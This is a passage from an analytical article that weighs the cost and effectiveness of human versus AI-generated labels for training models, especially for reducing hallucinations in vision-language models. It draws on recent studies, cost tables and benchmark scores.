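| Wage | Break-even with VLFeedback, published price | Break-even with RLAIF-V | Break-even with VLFeedback, more likely price |
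|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 3.5 min | 8.5 min | 19.4 min |
| $10 | 1.4 min | 3.4 min | 7.8 min |
| $17 | 0.8 min | 2.0 min | 4.6 min |

At five minutes per correction, RLHF-V's set costs more than RLAIF-V's if annotators earn $10 an hour, but less if they earn $4. Within these ranges, $1,000 always buys more AI labels than corrections. It buys 7,500 corrections at $4 an hour and two minutes each, still far fewer than 20,000 AI labels, and fewer than 300 corrections at $17 an hour and twelve minutes each.

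Cheaper annotators don't always save money. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of text labeling, crowdworkers nominally cost 41 cents per example and local students 69 cents, but the students were more accurate. According to the same study, AI companies sell access to their models at a loss, so today's prices may understate the cost of AI labels.

### Equal-cost trials on text

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) ran the closest equivalent to the missing trial. They trained three text-only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to be more helpful or to write better summaries, using equal budgets for human and AI data, from $100 to $1,000.

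The human comparisons came from existing datasets and were valued at $1.30 each. For the AI data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations and two candidate responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model voted 32 times on which response was better. Each pair cost about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries. $1,000 would therefore buy 769 human comparisons or, for helpfulness, about 98,000 AI ones.

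AI data did at least as well as human data at every shared budget. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which results leveled off or got slightly worse. Results with human data improved more slowly but kept improving. With 10,000 comparisons, which cost $13,000, human data beat the best AI result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never did so on summaries.

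Small sets of human comparisons could even make a model worse. Training on 230 of them cut the share of Qwen2.5's summaries that beat the reference summaries from 41% to 20%, and the model needed about 6,000 comparisons to recover.

The pattern matches the invented example, except that human labeling needed a budget 13 times the largest AI budget. But the human labels were rankings of other models' responses, which have also worked poorly for vision-language models, so the trial is weak evidence about corrections. The price of $1.30 also comes from a different annotation project. At 30 cents, $1,000 would buy 3,300 comparisons, which would probably still be too few, because Qwen2.5's summaries won only 31% of the time with 3,000.

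Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared human and AI labels on a task that depends more on human judgment. They trained small classifiers to detect hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments. Six crowdworkers labeled 5,000 comments, 3,800 for training and 1,200 for development and testing. GPT-5.2 labeled the whole pool of about 26,000. The scores below are macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1, balances missed cases against false alarms, and gives the hostile and non-hostile classes equal weight.

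| Training labels | Cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530 human | $44 | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.704 |
| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |

Three of the four classifiers performed about as well when trained on 3,800 human labels as on 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels, and the fourth did better with the GPT-5.2 labels. Three classifiers did better with the full AI-labeled set than with the full human-labeled set, which cost about ten times as much. The comparison closest to equal cost is between 530 human labels for $44, on comments the classifier was unsure about, and 24,774 AI labels for $28. Three classifiers scored 0.048 to 0.068 higher with the AI labels, and the fourth scored about the same with either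 set.

AI labels did this well even though the test treated the crowdworkers' majority view as correct, which should favor human labels. However, GPT-5.2 only had to read short comments, which is much easier for a language model than checking a long description against a photograph. The human labels were also simple judgments at 8 cents each, and they were used to train a classifier rather than a model that generates text. The trial therefore can't show how much a correction helps when it supplies the right words.

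Two of its findings probably do apply here. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were better when the model answered two narrow questions about each comment instead of one broad question, much as checking individual claims works better than rating whole responses. Adding more labels also didn't remove the model's systematic mistakes. On comments about border control, GPT-5.2 labeled hostility 49 percentage points more often than people did.

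A trial on images would need paid human judges, because the automatic graders are weak. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four automatic measures with the number of hallucinations people marked in conversations about images, and no correlation exceeded 0.33. At five minutes per response and $10 an hour, judging the 146 responses in MHumanEval would cost about $120 per trained model, so cost is unlikely to explain why nobody has run the trial.

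### Human labels for the difficult cases

A developer can also let a model label everything and pay people to fix only the doubtful labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, did this for text in five steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair of responses.
2. A reward model learns from these labels and then scores the same pairs.
3. The method keeps GPT-4o's label where the reward model clearly agrees with it and reverses the label where the reward model strongly disagrees.
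4. People label a batch of the remaining doubtful pairs.
5. A new reward model learns from the trusted labels and several copies of each human label, and the cycle repeats.

On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised agreement with human preferences from 74.7% to 89.6%. Xu and colleagues then used the final reward model to label the full dataset and trained a small model on it with DPO. Its responses beat the starting model's in 58.1% of comparisons, versus 55.7% with human labels for every pair and 49.2% with GPT-4o's labels alone. On summaries, using 7% of the human labels also gave a slightly better result than using all of them.

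However, the human labels in this experiment came from existing datasets, and before the test a reward model had reversed the 20% to 25% of them that didn't match its predictions. That probably made the preferences easier for another reward model to learn. 6% of a dataset this large is still about 9,700 labels, which would cost about $2,900 at 30 cents each.

For images, the method can also miss errors the labeler makes consistently, because it finds mistakes that conflict with the labeler's usual pattern. If the labeler regularly confuses left and right, the reward model learns the same confusion, and people may never see those pairs.

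*ACT as Human* (2025) tests a similar idea with multimodal models. GPT-4o checks its own labels to find the ones that people should review. Ideally, the share they review matches GPT-4o's error rate, so they review 20% of the labels if it is wrong 20% of the time. Reviewing only that share left a performance gap on all six datasets because GPT-4o missed some of its errors, but reviewing another 10% of the labels nearly closed the gap on four. If people reviewed 30% of an open model's labels at 30 cents each, the average price per label would rise from about 5 to 14 cents, and $1,000 would buy about 7,000 labels.

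Simply mixing the two kinds of data is less promising. Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 between human and AI data in several ways, and on average the mixtures almost never beat the better of the two sources alone. In RLAIF-V, adding human corrections to AI labels reduced hallucination further, but the researchers didn't hold the cost equal.

People can also approve model-generated data, as in DreamRealm. At 18 cents per approved pair, $1,000 buys about 5,500 pairs. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open model, on its original training examples and 27,000 such pairs, which would cost about $4,900. The model's hallucination rate fell from 30.3% to 8.7% on Object HalBench and from 47.9% to 27.1% on MMHal-Bench. But ordinary fine-tuning on the original examples alone lowered these rates to 11.0% and 35.4%. The approved pairs and the new training method together therefore lowered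 the rate by only about two more points on Object HalBench, which tests for invented objects, and about eight more on the broader MMHal-Bench.

### When human labels could still win

Human labels are most likely to beat AI labels at equal cost on images where the AI labeler misses many errors. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tests how well models find the exact hallucinated words in long captions. GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 out of 1 on errors inserted into correct captions, but only 0.07 on errors that captioning models had made. The best model on these real errors, Qwen3.5-397B, found 16% of the hallucinated words, and only 15% of the words it marked were hallucinated. Errors in spatial relations were the most common type, and most models found fewer than 15% of them.

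This test is stricter than claim checking, since a model that notices an error but marks the wrong words gets little credit. But models also do poorly on easier tasks. Mickus and colleagues had Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, sort responses into five types of hallucination or a sixth category for none. Its answer matched at least one of three annotators for only 46% to 57% of responses, depending on which model had written them.

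AI labels also become less reliable as the target model improves. *HalDec-Bench* found errors in 26.6% of sentences by ShareGPT, an older captioning model, but in only 6.5% of GPT-5's. Suppose an AI labeler rejects 80% of false sentences and 10% of true ones. About 74% of the ShareGPT sentences it rejects are false, compared with 36% for GPT-5. More careful human annotators would avoid many of these false alarms, but each error they found would cost more.

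In specialist fields, even strong labelers disagree. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) had three models judge Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers about satellite and aerial images. They put its hallucination rate at 45%, 50% and 56%, so they disagreed on at least a tenth of the answers. The rates differed partly because GPT-5.2 was stricter about faulty reasoning.

But at $100 an hour and five minutes per correction, $1,000 buys only 120 corrections from a specialist. To be worth the cost, these would have to help as much as the 20,000 labels the same money buys from an open model, which seems plausible only if that model can barely interpret the images.

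Human labels could also outperform AI labels if the AI labeler makes the same errors as the target model. *HalDec-Bench* measures how well models tell correct sentences from incorrect ones. The scores below are the percent chance that a model rates a random correct sentence above a random incorrect one, so guessing scores 50.

| Labeler | LLaVA-NeXT's captions | GPT-4o's captions | Gemini 3 Pro's captions | Average over eight captioning models |
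|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 72B | 56.6 | 56.7 | 53.0 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.9 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.6 | 66.1 | 52.9 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 74.8 | 66.0 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| GPT-5 | 86.0 | 72.3 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.2 | 80.7 | 54.2 | 79.8 |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 have nearly the same average, but GPT-4o is eight points worse on its own captions, which suggests that it overlooks some of its own mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro also scores low on its own captions, but the errors in those captions may simply be hard to see, since no model in the benchmark scored above 62.2 on them.

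### How much labelers have improved

The strongest reply to these concerns is that current labelers are much better than those used for the early AI-labeled datasets. Gemini 3 Pro's average in *HalDec-Bench* is 14 points above GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4V. Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters, also scores higher on average than GPT-4o, so a developer can now run a better labeler on rented GPUs.

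The 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT does little better than guessing when it judges whole sentences, yet labels from the 34-billion-parameter version produced LLaVA-1.5's large improvement in RLAIF-V. A model that judges whole sentences poorly can evidently still provide useful training data when it checks single claims and compares several responses. Low scores on detection benchmarks therefore don't show that a model's labels are useless, especially for object errors.

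They do make it risky to buy labels without testing the labeler on the relevant images, and *ACT as Human* recommends measuring a labeler's accuracy first. Having people check 200 responses would cost about $170 at five minutes each. The rest of a $1,000 budget would buy about 16,700 instructions checked by an open model, compared with 20,300 for the full budget. If the hallucination rate levels off before 16,700 instructions, losing the other 3,600 will make little difference.
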